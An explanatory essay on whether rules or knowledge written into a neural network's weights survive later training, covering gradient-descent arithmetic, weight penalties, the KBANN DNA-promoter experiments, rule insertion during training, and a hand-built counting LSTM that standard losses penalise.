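# Does knowledge written into a neural network's weights survive training?

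## What it means for inserted knowledge to survive training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Designers normally start the weights at small random values, and training then finds better ones from examples. A designer who already knows something about the task can instead choose starting values that make the network follow a known rule before training. Researchers were doing this by the end of the 1980s, with small networks and hand-written rules. Something comparable happens to language models today when an engineer edits a fact into the weights, or trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and somebody else then trains it further.

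Training changes the same weights that store the inserted knowledge. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, described the early work as three steps: insert rules into a network, refine the network on examples, and extract the improved rules. A partly wrong rule ought to change when the examples contradict it, so a change to an inserted rule is not automatically a loss. But designers also insert rules because examples are scarce. Tresp, Hollatz and Ahmad, in *Representing Probabilistic Rules with Networks of Gaussian Basis Functions* (1997), give the case of a rare fatal disease: the training set may contain hardly any patients who have it, while medical theory has plenty to offer. Where there are no examples, training can only leave the rule unchanged or damage it.

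### One rule in one weight

The smallest possible network has one input $x$, one weight $w$, and the output $wx$. To insert the rule "the output is four times the input", a designer sets the weight to $w_0 = 4$. If the output equals the input in the training examples, the weight that fits them best is $w^* = 1$.

Training needs a measure of how badly the network fits, and this is the loss. Half the average squared error on the examples gives

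$$L(w) = \frac{k}{2}(w - w^*)^2,$$

where k is the average of x² over the training inputs. A large k means that the examples constrain this weight strongly. If x happens to be zero in every example, k is zero and the examples carry no information about the weight.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by small repeated steps. It takes the slope of the loss at the current weight, here $k(w - w^*)$, multiplies it by a small number η (the learning rate), and subtracts the result from the weight. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance to $w^*$ by the same factor, and after t steps

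$$w_t = w^* + (1 - \eta k)^t (w_0 - w^*).$$

With η = 0.1 and k = 1, the weight falls from 4 to 3.7 after one step, to about 2.05 after ten and to about 1.02 after fifty, when almost nothing of the inserted 4 remains. In a larger network the loss usually has many low points, and Tresp and colleagues note that the starting weights can still determine which one training reaches. Apart from this effect, they write, training to convergence eliminates the initialization completely.

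When k = 0, however, the slope is zero, so the weight stays at 4 however long training lasts. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes the same effect in networks with many weights and few examples, where some directions in the space of weights never receive an update and the starting values there persist indefinitely. Random starting values that persist leave noise that makes the network worse on new inputs, but a designer who inserts a rule wants it to persist.

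This holds only for plain gradient descent, however. Many training set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, whatever the examples contain. With decay of strength λ and k = 0, the weight after t steps is $4(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$, which tends to zero. For η = λ = 0.1, it falls to about 1.46 after a hundred steps. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that in a layered network without non-linear units, the part of the first layer that the training inputs never touch is multiplied by $(1 - \eta\lambda/m)$ at each step, where m is the number of inputs. According to a proof in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (2026), the part of the weights that the updates cannot reach stays constant without decay, but decay pulls every coordinate toward zero.

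Real rules take more than one weight. Tresp, Hollatz and Ahmad, in *Network Structuring And Training Using Rule-based Knowledge* (1992), gave a recipe for rules about quantities. One rule in that paper, about house prices in Boston, reads roughly: if a neighbourhood's houses have about 5.4 rooms and its schools about 20.2 pupils per teacher, then a home is worth about 14,000 dollars. The "if" part becomes a bump-shaped function $b_i(x)$, a Gaussian, which is high near those two values and falls off away from them. The "then" part becomes a number $w_i$. With several rules the network's output is their weighted average,

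$$y(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, b_i(x)}{\sum_i b_i(x)}.$$

If a second rule assigns 34,000 dollars and a neighbourhood matches both premises equally well, the network predicts 24,000. The centres and widths of the bumps and the numbers $w_i$ are all adjustable, so all of them are open to gradient descent afterwards. (Logical rules over true-or-false features need another translation, into connection weights and thresholds.)

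### Drift, overwriting and disuse

Inserted knowledge can be lost through drift, overwriting or disuse. Drift is a gradual movement of the weights away from their inserted values, whether or not behaviour changes, and is measured by the distance between the weights before and after training. Overwriting means that the network no longer behaves as the inserted rule requires. Testing for it involves comparing the network's outputs with the rule, including on inputs absent from the training data. Disuse means that the inserted weights are still in place but the output no longer depends on them. The test for disuse is ablation, which involves switching off the inserted weights and checking whether the output changes.

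In a slightly larger network, these tests can give different results. Let the output be $vwx + ux$, so that the inserted weight $w$ acts through a second weight $v$, and a separate path with weight $u$ can bypass both. The designer starts with $v = 1$, $w = 4$ and $u = 0$.

| Weights after training | Distance w has moved | Output for x = 1 | Same, with w switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1, w = 4, u = 0 (as inserted) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
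| v = 2, w = 2, u = 0 (drift alone) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| v = 1, w = 1, u = 0 (overwriting) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| v = 0, w = 4, u = 1 (disuse, rule gone) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v = 0, w = 4, u = 4 (disuse, rule relearned elsewhere) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A test based only on distance would flag the drifted network, which still obeys the rule perfectly, and would pass both networks in which w no longer affects the output. Distance can mislead in many more ways in large networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same, and *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) points out that such reshuffling makes the distance arbitrarily large.

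Measurements also show that how far a network's weights move is a poor guide to how much its outputs change. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) compared the two while training an image classifier and found no consistent positive correlation. For changes from one pass through the data to the next, the correlation was negative for most of training. The weights' distance from their starting point had a clear positive relation to the change in outputs, but that relation shifted as training went on.

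In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which measurements predict forgetting. They trained a small network on two tasks, one with images of digits and one with images of clothing, then continued training on the digits only and recorded how much skill it lost on the clothing. Measures of weight change predicted that loss weakly, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 (1 would be perfect prediction). The change in the network's output probabilities on the digits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, predicted it much better, with an R² of 0.96. In language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which amounts to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Output change is therefore a better general warning of forgetting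 than weight change, but neither replaces testing the rule itself.

Checking whether the rule survives can miss a loss if the check uses only training inputs. In the earlier example of a single weight with k = 0 and weight decay, every training example has x = 0, so the output is zero and the training error stays constant while the weight shrinks from 4 toward zero. Only an input with x ≠ 0 would reveal the change. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that a learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in performance. They object to both of the usual definitions of forgetting, as movement of parameters and as falling scores on old tasks.

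Inserted knowledge can remain in the weights after the behaviour it produced has stopped. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled small programs into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and then fine-tuned it on a different task. The original skill appeared to vanish, but often it was still there beneath a small amount of added processing, which they call a wrapper, and removing a few weights or neurons brought it back. Ablating (switching off) the inserted part shows whether the network relies on it, while ablating other parts can show that the inserted part still works.

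Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that knowledge can disappear from a model's output long before the model loses it internally. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sentences that used only half of its rules. The share of deleted rules in the models' output quickly fell from about one half to nearly zero. For orders of magnitude more steps, however, the models still represented a deleted rule and a surviving rule with the same meaning almost identically, and could still use the deleted rule in a text to predict what came next. Much later, accumulated noise in the updates wore that ability away too. These models had learned their grammar through training rather than having it written in by hand. Gradient descent treats learned and hand-built weights the same way, since each step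 depends on the weights' values and not their origin, but hand-built weights may be arranged very differently, so these time spans may not apply to them.

The timing of a test can also mislead. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies and then only on new people. Under certain conditions, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts stayed out of the training data, and then slowly and permanently declined. Early in the training on new people, a shift common to all the stored facts had hidden the old answers, and learning the new facts undid most of that shift. Anyone who measured accuracy only at the lowest point would have concluded that the old facts were erased, when they were mostly still stored but hidden.

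### Four ways to train without losing the rules

In 1992, Tresp and colleagues named four treatments for a network that starts from expert rules: forget, freeze, correct and internal teacher. They did not test the four against one another, so the list is best read as a set of options. The paper's one detailed experiment, on Boston housing prices, is about pruning a trained network and extracting rules from it. Most later methods are variations on these four treatments.

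"Forget" means ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, stopped early so that some of the rule remains. In the one-weight example, the fraction of the original gap left after t steps is $(1 - \eta k)^t$. With η = 0.1, ten steps leave 35 per cent of the gap for a weight with k = 1 and 90 per cent for one with k = 0.1. Training therefore first erases the parts of the rule that the examples affect most strongly, which is sensible if the examples are trustworthy. But nothing holds the weights in place, so training a little longer erases a little more of the rule.

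Under "freeze", the designer excludes the original parameters from training and adds a new bump wherever the prediction and the data differ strongly. The network then learns a correction that is added to its original output. This ensures a perfect score on the weight test, but it guarantees less about behaviour. In the small network above, if v = 1 and w = 4 are fixed and training adjusts u, then u settles at −3 and the output for x = 1 is 1. The rule is intact in the weights and still affects the output, but the output violates it. In the Gaussian networks the damage is more limited, because a bump acts mainly near its own centre and the original rules keep most of their influence elsewhere.

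The treatment they call "correct" is a weight penalty. It adds to the loss a term that grows as the parameters $q_j$ leave their initial values:

$$E_P = \frac{a}{2}\sum_j \left(q_j - q_j^{\text{init}}\right)^2.$$

For the single weight, the total slope is now $k(w - w^*) + a(w - w_0)$. Setting it to zero gives the resting point

$$w = \frac{k w^* + a w_0}{k + a}.$$

With k = a = 1 the weight settles at 2.5, halfway between the rule's value and the data's. With k = 1 and a = 9 it settles at 3.7. Training without the penalty passes through 3.7 after one step and 2.5 between the sixth and seventh, but the penalised weight stays where it settled however long training runs. The formula is a weighted average, and a expresses how much evidence the rule is worth compared with the examples. In the 1997 paper, Tresp and colleagues give this a Bayesian reading, in which the expert states in advance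 how probable different parameter values are and the data then update those probabilities. Where k = 0, the penalty leaves the weight at 4, whereas ordinary weight decay would pull it toward zero. Shavlik concluded that weights in a rule-based network should decay toward their initial values instead.

A weight penalty protects numbers, however, and the experiments of Luo and colleagues show how little that can mean for behaviour. A pull toward the starting weights preserved their models' internal representation of the deleted rules, in some runs for the whole of training. The models stopped producing those rules just as quickly as before. Weight decay had the reverse effect on the representation and destroyed it after roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where that was shorter than the time the noise alone would have taken. (In the one-weight example $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is a hundred steps, the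 point at which 4 had shrunk to 1.46.)

The "internal teacher" penalises changes in the output:

$$E_P = \frac{a}{2}\int \left(NN_{\text{init}}(x) - NN(x)\right)^2 dx,$$

where $NN_{\text{init}}$ is the network as the designer built it and $NN$ the network in training. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Tresp and colleagues approximate it by drawing inputs at random, letting the initial network supply the answers, and mixing these artificial examples with the real ones. The proportion of the mixture sets the strength a. They see an advantage in that an expert can often judge how reliable a rule's predictions are, and can hardly judge how far some obscure parameter should be free to move. An output penalty also ignores harmless drift. The change from v = 1, w = 4 to v = 2, w = 2 costs nothing under it and would cost something under "correct".

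The penalty's effect then depends on which inputs the teacher answers. For the single weight, the penalty equals $\frac{a}{2}m(w-4)^2$, where m is the average of x² over the teacher's inputs. If those inputs all have x = 0, as the training examples did in the case k = 0, then m is zero and the penalty does not protect the weight. The 1992 formula avoids this by covering the whole input space, which is feasible when each input consists of thirteen facts about a neighbourhood, but much less so when an input can be any English text.

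Benjamin and colleagues measured output change only on stored examples from earlier tasks. They trained a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and stored 1,024 old examples with the network's former answers to them. Penalising changes in those answers preserved the first task better than simply retraining on the same examples. It also worked better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for the old task, but worse than synaptic intelligence, another importance-weighted penalty.

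## Rules for recognising DNA promoters

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that automatically translates logical rules into a network and then trains the network on examples. McCulloch and Pitts had already described logical rules as networks of on-off units in 1943, and Towell and Shavlik claim as new only the idea of training a network built that way.

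### From a rule to weights

In a KBANN network each conclusion has its own unit, which receives links from the units for its conditions. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and subtracts a threshold, the bias θ. The result is the net input z, and the unit's output is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i a_i - \theta.$$

The output is close to 1 when z is well above zero and close to 0 when z is well below it. To insert a rule, KBANN gives each link from a positive condition the weight v and each link from a negated condition the weight −v. It sets the bias to (P − ½)v, where P is the number of positive conditions. Towell and Shavlik usually chose v = 4 because it worked well in their experiments.

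Take the rule "A if B, C, D and not E". It has three positive conditions, so for v = 4 the bias is 10. When the rule applies, B, C and D together contribute 12 and E contributes nothing, which leaves a net input of +2 and an output of 0.88. If any one condition fails, the net input is −2 and the output 0.12. A larger v separates the two cases more sharply:

| | v = 4 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Net input when the rule applies | +2 | +5 |
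| Output when the rule applies | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| Output when one condition fails | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Gradient factor a(1 − a) when the rule applies | 0.105 | 0.0067 |
| Output of a second rule of the same form, with B, C and D supplied by rules that apply | 0.64 | 0.992 |

The last row matters because some rules take the outputs of other rules as inputs. With v = 4, each layer outputs a weaker "true" than it received, and after two layers the output is down to 0.64. Larger weights would reduce this loss, but the gradient factor is a reason to avoid them.

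When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit. Another unit, with weights v and bias v/2, switches on if at least one of them does. The system then adds links of weight zero between all units in neighbouring layers and changes every weight by a small random amount. These changes barely affect the untrained network, but training can strengthen the added links, so the network can learn conditions that the expert left out.

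### Saturation

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the logistic function at the unit the weight feeds. That slope is a(1 − a), where a is the unit's output. It is largest, 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and almost zero when the output is near 0 or 1. A unit with an output near 0 or 1 is saturated. Raising v from 4 to 10 makes the slope of the rule unit above about sixteen times smaller, so the same error signal changes its incoming weights that much less.

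Under squared error, the signal that reaches an output unit is (a − d)·a(1 − a), where a is the unit's output and d is the desired output. Although a − d grows with the mistake, a(1 − a) shrinks as the output approaches 0 or 1, so a network that is completely wrong hardly changes. KBANN networks often start with outputs near 0 or 1, because the inserted rules produce such outputs whether or not the rules are correct. For example, if an output unit needs two conditions and neither holds, then with v = 4 its net input is −6 and its output is 0.0025. If the right answer is 1, the mistake is almost as large as possible, but the size of the signal is only about 0.0025.

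Towell and Shavlik therefore replaced squared error with cross-entropy:

$$E = -\sum_i \left[(1-d_i)\log_2(1-a_i) + d_i\log_2 a_i\right].$$

Its slope with respect to the net input is proportional to a − d alone, because the factor a(1 − a) cancels. In the example, the signal becomes about 400 times larger, ignoring a constant that comes from the base of the logarithm. They report that the change shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

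However, the cancellation happens only at the output. For a rule unit inside the network, the factor a(1 − a) still applies to the links that carry the rule's conditions, but not to the link that carries its conclusion onward. If the rule applies and all weights equal v, then for the same error signal from further up, the first update to the outgoing link is proportional to a, and the first update to an incoming link is proportional to v·a(1 − a). These values are 0.88 and 0.42 when v = 4, and 0.993 and 0.066 when v = 10. If the examples contradict a strongly inserted rule, training will therefore at first weaken the outgoing link much faster than it changes the rule's conditions, so the network is more likely to stop using the rule than to rewrite it.

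### The promoter experiments

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds. Towell and Shavlik used fourteen rules that a colleague had drawn from the biological literature. The top rule requires "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires a pattern in each of two regions, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their distance from the start of the gene. Four alternative rules define the pattern for each region, such as the letters TATAAT at a fixed position, and four more define conformation.

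The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The untrained rules accepted none of the 106 as a promoter because they require an exact match at every letter they specify. They were therefore right on half of the examples, and Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules were useless as a classifier.

In the main test, the researchers trained networks on 105 of the 106 examples, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every example. With eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of small random disturbances, that came to 11,660 networks. After training, KBANN made significantly fewer errors than ordinary networks with 23 hidden units and random starting weights. It also made fewer errors than five other learning methods. The scoring was lenient to every method, because an example counted as an error only if a method got it wrong in most of the eleven orderings.

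KBANN's advantage over ordinary networks was greatest when training examples were scarce. In a separate test on 26 held-out sequences, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than theirs after training on a few examples, and about four points lower after training on the largest set. With about fifteen examples, KBANN came within five points of the error rate it reached with eighty, whereas the ordinary networks needed more than fifty to approach their own.

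Their second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a gene's copy. On the largest training set, ordinary networks overtook KBANN by about two points. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from reaching a solution very different from the one the rules describe. If so, the inserted knowledge lasted long enough to do harm. They also suggest that the rules may have been too sparse to help much.

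They also tested whether the inserted weights helped beyond the wiring that came with them. A copy of the promoter network with the same connections but random weights trained more slowly and did worse on new examples than the original. They also tried an ordinary network that began with links only to the letters mentioned in the rules. After they restored a few of the missing links, it did better than the fully connected version, but even at its best it was significantly worse than KBANN. The starting weights therefore still influenced the result when training ended. However, training generally stopped early, once every output was within 0.25 of its target on 99 per cent of the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence would remain after much longer training.

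### Deliberately damaged rules

Towell and Shavlik tested how wrong the rules could be before they did harm by damaging them at random and training again. The trained network still beat an ordinary one when they added one spurious condition for every two real ones, or when they deleted up to a tenth of the rules. Reversing conditions, so that "must be T" became "must not be T", hurt performance most. With 30 per cent of the conditions reversed, KBANN did worse than a network that started with no rules.

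Reversing conditions in the rules did lasting harm, so training evidently did not erase every effect of what the designer inserted. Either the network still partly applied the false conditions, or the bad starting point had led training to a poorer solution. Error rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Adding entire random rules had almost no effect, and Towell and Shavlik think it likely that most of these rules never matched any example. Each had about four conditions, and a random sequence satisfies a four-condition rule only once in 256 cases. With v = 4, such a rule has a net input of −10 when one condition holds, and its gradient factor is about 0.00005, so training can hardly change it. The rule probably stays in the weights exactly as inserted and has no effect until a sequence matches it. A network may therefore appear robust to a bad rule in a test only because no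 example has matched the rule yet.

### Better accuracy is not survival

The untrained rules rejected all 53 promoters, so a trained network that recognises most of them must disagree with the rules on those. If the rules had survived intact, accuracy would have stayed at 50 per cent, so the improvement is evidence that training overwrote them, at least taken together. Towell and Shavlik intended this, since they wanted to refine an approximate theory. But accuracy alone is not enough to determine which of the fourteen rules changed, or whether the changed ones became better rules.

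Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* partly answered the question in 1991 by turning trained networks back into rules. Their method groups a unit's links by similar weight, deletes groups that make no difference, and looks for rules of the form "if N of these M conditions are true". In the rules extracted from a promoter network, a promoter needs only the minus-35 and minus-10 regions, and conformation and its four rules are gone. The rules for the two regions now accept partial matches, and some letters count more heavily than others for or against the conclusion.

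EITHER, a system that edits written rules directly without any network, dropped the same rules, so Towell and Shavlik attribute the loss to the data. That seems right, but it does not settle what happened in the weights. The method deletes a group of links if every training example that was classified correctly remains so without it, which amounts to an ablation test on the training examples. By that test the network no longer needed conformation, and on the definitions used so far this is disuse. The unit for conformation might still have responded to its old patterns, and the extracted rules would look the same. (In these runs all weights also decayed gently, so a rule that the network no longer used would have faded if training had gone on.)

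### Do the units keep their meaning?

To name the extracted rules, the method assumes that training does not significantly change what each unit represents. The unit that began as "minus-10" is still treated as "minus-10" after training, and the conditions that now activate it become the refined minus-10 rule.

Their support for the assumption was informal. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote that observation of trained networks suggests it is valid. The other paper of that year made the stronger claim that examination "validates" it. Towell and Shavlik (1993) were more careful in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, writing that meanings are usually quite stable but that work by Sutton in 1986 suggests this may not hold in general. None of these statements comes with a number, such as how many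 units kept their meaning, or with a criterion for a significant shift.

Some findings suggest that the units kept their original meanings. The letters named in the original promoter rules were still important in the extracted rules, so the units for the two regions were still responding to much the same evidence. Towell and colleagues also observed that after training, units built from rules almost always had outputs near 0 or 1, while units added with random weights did so less reliably. But a unit can still have outputs near 0 or 1 after training has changed what it responds to. The accuracy of the extracted rules isn't evidence that the meanings survived either, because it would be the same whatever the units were called.

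The promoter results support the assumption that units keep their meaning if this only requires a unit to still concern the minus-10 region, but contradict it if the unit must be on exactly when the expert's minus-10 rule is true. The original rule required an exact match, and the extracted ones do not. The weaker sense is enough for reading off a refined rule, but a designer who needs the original rule to hold needs the stronger one. The direct test would be to compare each unit's output with its rule on many sequences, before and after training. Towell and Shavlik do not report such a comparison.

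Katz had also mapped rules into a network in 1989, but to get faster answers. During learning, his system built new connections that bypassed the intermediate steps. According to Towell and Shavlik, the network quickly lost its resemblance to its rules, and nobody could read its corrections back as rules.

### Holding the weights in place

Ordinary KBANN training corresponds to the treatment that Tresp and colleagues called "forget". Towell and Shavlik also tried adding a penalty for leaving the original rules:

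$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}.$$

This penalty levels off as a weight moves away from its starting value, unlike a plain squared penalty. It is 0.2λ for a weight that has moved by 0.5 and 0.9λ for one that has moved by 3, and it never exceeds λ for any single weight. The pull back towards the starting value is strongest at a distance of about 0.6 and fades beyond that, so the penalty discourages many small changes but offers little resistance once the examples have pushed a weight far away. This suits an expert who wants to read the trained network, because most of the original conditions stay recognisable and the few real corrections stand out. It is poorly suited to protecting a rule that must not change. Towell and Shavlik report that the penalty's main effect was to make the network more readable, and none of the experiments in the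 1994 paper use it.

In the splice-junction network, they froze the units that represent definitions in the rules, such as the letter Y standing for "C or T". These definitions are notational conventions, which training examples should not alter. Training could not change these units' incoming weights or biases, so a frozen unit fed directly by the DNA sequence always computes the same function. Its outgoing links could still change, so training could remove its influence on later units.

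### Correct rules damaged by missing ones

Training can also spoil a rule that the examples do not contradict. Opitz and Shavlik (1993), in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warn that when an expert's theory lacks some rules, training can corrupt the original ones, even correct ones. Towell and Shavlik explain that KBANN normally adds no units during training, so it can accommodate a missing rule only by altering an existing rule until it covers the cases of both.

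A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that A is true if B and C hold, or if D and E hold, and that the expert knew only the first rule. KBANN builds one unit for A with weights of 4 from B and C, weights of about zero from D and E, and a bias of 6. Before training, the unit correctly outputs 0.88 when only B and C are true. Suppose training then uses all sixteen combinations of the four conditions. Because the two rules are symmetric, the best fit gives all four conditions equal weight, so the unit's output depends only on how many are true. Exactly two conditions are true in six of the combinations, and A is true in two of those six, so training with cross-entropy moves the output for every such pair towards one third. The trained network's output when only B and C are true is therefore "no", even though the inserted rule was correct and consistent with every training example.

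More data would not help, since the training set already contained every possible case. Opitz and Shavlik, in *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, report a similar result for a complete KBANN network. They left one rule out of a small theory, trained the network on all possible examples of the full theory, and found that it still could not fully learn the concept. They conclude that KBANN is good at removing superfluous rules and conditions but cannot add a new rule.

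Their remedy, TopGen, adds new units that can learn the missing rule. It trains the KBANN network, counts how often each unit seems to be wrongly on or wrongly off, and adds units where the errors arise. For example, if a unit that stands for "at least one of these" is off too often, TopGen gives it another alternative, with links from all the inputs. It then trains the enlarged networks and continues from the best one. The longer account, *Dynamically adding symbolically meaningful nodes to knowledge-based neural networks*, reports experiments on four real-world problems and an artificial chess problem, which confirmed that it matters where units are added. TopGen was significantly more accurate than KBANN in several of the real-world domains. As with KBANN, though, higher accuracy is only indirect evidence about whether the old rules survived. The extra units remove one reason for training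 to distort those rules, but the original weights can still change.

### Putting rules back during training

In 2004, a decade after the KBANN paper, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler discussed KBANN and a similar system in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. They saw a risk that the network would lose its initial knowledge during training, when that knowledge ought to influence the training. They wanted learning and background knowledge to interact continuously, but wrote that how to achieve this was "as yet entirely unclear".

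In *Guiding Backprop by Inserting Rules*, Bader, Hölldobler and Marques later tried inserting rules repeatedly during training. They had observed, though they show no data for it, that training quickly finds very general rules on its own and very probably overwrites very specific ones inserted beforehand. This can happen even though, in the case of a single weight, a rule that few examples touch changes slowly. In a network, a specific rule shares its output unit with everything else. Training follows the majority of the examples, as Bader and colleagues put it, and the majority can shift the output against a rule whose own weights have barely moved.

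The task was to decide whether a finished game of noughts and crosses is a win for X. The data set contains all 958 possible final boards. The network began with one hidden unit. After every 100 training cycles, a program collected the boards the network got wrong, looked for squares that were the same on many of them, and made a rule from those squares. It then added a hidden unit for the rule, with weights of size ω. The comparison set ω to zero, which amounted to adding a unit with random weights.

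Over 50 runs per setting, the networks with random extra units stopped improving at a mean squared error of about 0.01. Inserted rules brought the error lower in the later cycles, but with ω = 5, the strongest setting, the networks did not learn very well. One inserted rule matched only 38 boards, yet after further training errors fell from 99 to 26. At least 35 of the 73 corrections were therefore on boards the rule did not match, and Bader and colleagues think the rule had given training a better starting point. All these results are for boards used in training, because they kept no separate test set.

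The trouble at ω = 5 came from bad rules. One of them classified a board as a win for X whenever X held the top right and bottom left corners, regardless of the centre square between them, and 42 boards that X had not won met this condition. Each time the program inserted the rule, the network unlearned it during training. The boards that had led to the rule were still misclassified afterwards, so the program derived the same rule from them and inserted it again.

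## A perfect counting network that training makes worse

The promoter rules were rough, and Towell and Shavlik wanted training to change them. When the inserted knowledge is completely correct, any change in the network's behavior makes it worse. Small artificial languages make this case easy to study because a designer can work out the right answer for every string.

One such language, written $a^nb^n$, contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. It can't tell from the a's when they will stop, but after the first b, the b's must continue until they match the a's in number, and then the string must end. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't do this for every n, because the task needs a count that can grow without limit. If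 the machine has 50 states, at least two different numbers of a's between 1 and 51 must leave it in the same state, and it then has to continue both strings in the same way.

### A counter built from gates

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such a counter by hand, following a general recipe that Weiss and colleagues had published in 2018. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a few numbers, its memory cells, from each step of a sequence to the next. The update of a cell is

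$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters. Both are logistic units with outputs between 0 and 1. An output gate $o_t$ determines how much of the cell the rest of the network receives, through $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$.

For exact counting, both $f_t$ and $i_t$ must equal 1 at every step. A logistic unit never quite reaches 1, but Lan and colleagues gave these gates a bias of 127, which brings their output so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. Weights of 127 from the symbol a and −127 from the symbol b make the candidate +1 for a and −1 for b. The cell therefore adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b, so for aabb it holds 1, 2, 1 and 0.

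Two other cells hold a constant 1. The output gates let through only the cell for the current symbol. After an a, the output layer therefore receives a constant and assigns a probability of 0.7 to another a and 0.3 to a b, as in the random process that generates the strings. After a b, the output layer receives the count. If the count is positive, it predicts another b. If the count is zero, all its inputs are zero and its prediction depends only on its bias, which Lan and colleagues set to predict the end of the string.

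The saturation matters because small errors add up. If the forget gate's output is 1 − δ, then after n a's and n b's the cell holds roughly −n²δ instead of zero. With a bias of 10 rather than 127, δ is about 0.000045. The final count is then off by only 0.02 for n = 20, but by about 95 for n = 1,500. On short training strings, a gate that leaks therefore gives almost the same count as one that doesn't.

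The hand-built network made no errors on any string from n = 1 to n = 1,500, and Lan and colleagues state that it is correct for every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the training set, starting weights, penalties and stopping rule. The trained network with the lowest loss on held-out strings had trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings that were one b short, because one of its memory cells had become a leaky counter. Across all strings up to n = 1,500, it predicted 77.3 per cent of the fully determined symbols correctly. That figure overstates its ability to count, because a network that always predicted b would also get most of those symbols right.

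### Why the correct network has a higher loss

Training might simply have failed to find the correct weights. Lan and colleagues argue instead that the usual losses rank worse networks above the correct one. They considered cross-entropy alone and with two common penalties: L1, which adds the absolute values of all weights, and L2, which adds their squares. A factor λ sets the strength of each penalty. Around each network they took a random two-dimensional slice through the space of weights and calculated the loss at 51 × 51 points. These are the lowest values they found:

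| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the selected trained network | Near the best network trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Under plain cross-entropy, a network with an accuracy of about 65 per cent has a very slightly lower loss than one that is always right, because the training sample is finite. No string in the training set had more than 21 a's, so after 21 a's the next symbol was always b. The correct network gives that b a probability of 0.3. Another network can lower the training loss by giving it a probability near 1, although the language contains longer strings. Every sample has accidents like this, and training that fully minimises the loss will fit them.

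The penalties have a much larger effect. In the hand-built network, the squares of the weights and biases that saturate the gates and candidates sum to about 403,000, and the output layer adds only about 1,100. With λ = 0.1, the L2 penalty is therefore about 40,000, against a cross-entropy of 0.358, so no improvement in prediction could offset it. Replacing the constant 127 with 20 would also have worked over the tested range, with the count off by only 0.005 at n = 1,500, but the penalty would still be about 1,100, some 26 times the total loss found near the selected trained network.

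Saturation also leaves only the L2 penalty acting on each gate's bias, as with the single weight with k = 0 under weight decay. The bias should shrink until the leak starts to raise the loss on the training strings, and by then the network can no longer count to 1,500. Lan and colleagues only compared losses around finished networks, so they did not run this experiment.

### Training from a perfect start

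In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did start training from correct networks. They report that the networks were "actively pushed away" from these starting points by the standard objectives. They used small free-form recurrent networks rather than LSTMs. In these networks, any unit can connect to any other, and each has its own activation function. The six tasks were $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$, matched brackets of one kind, matched brackets of two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

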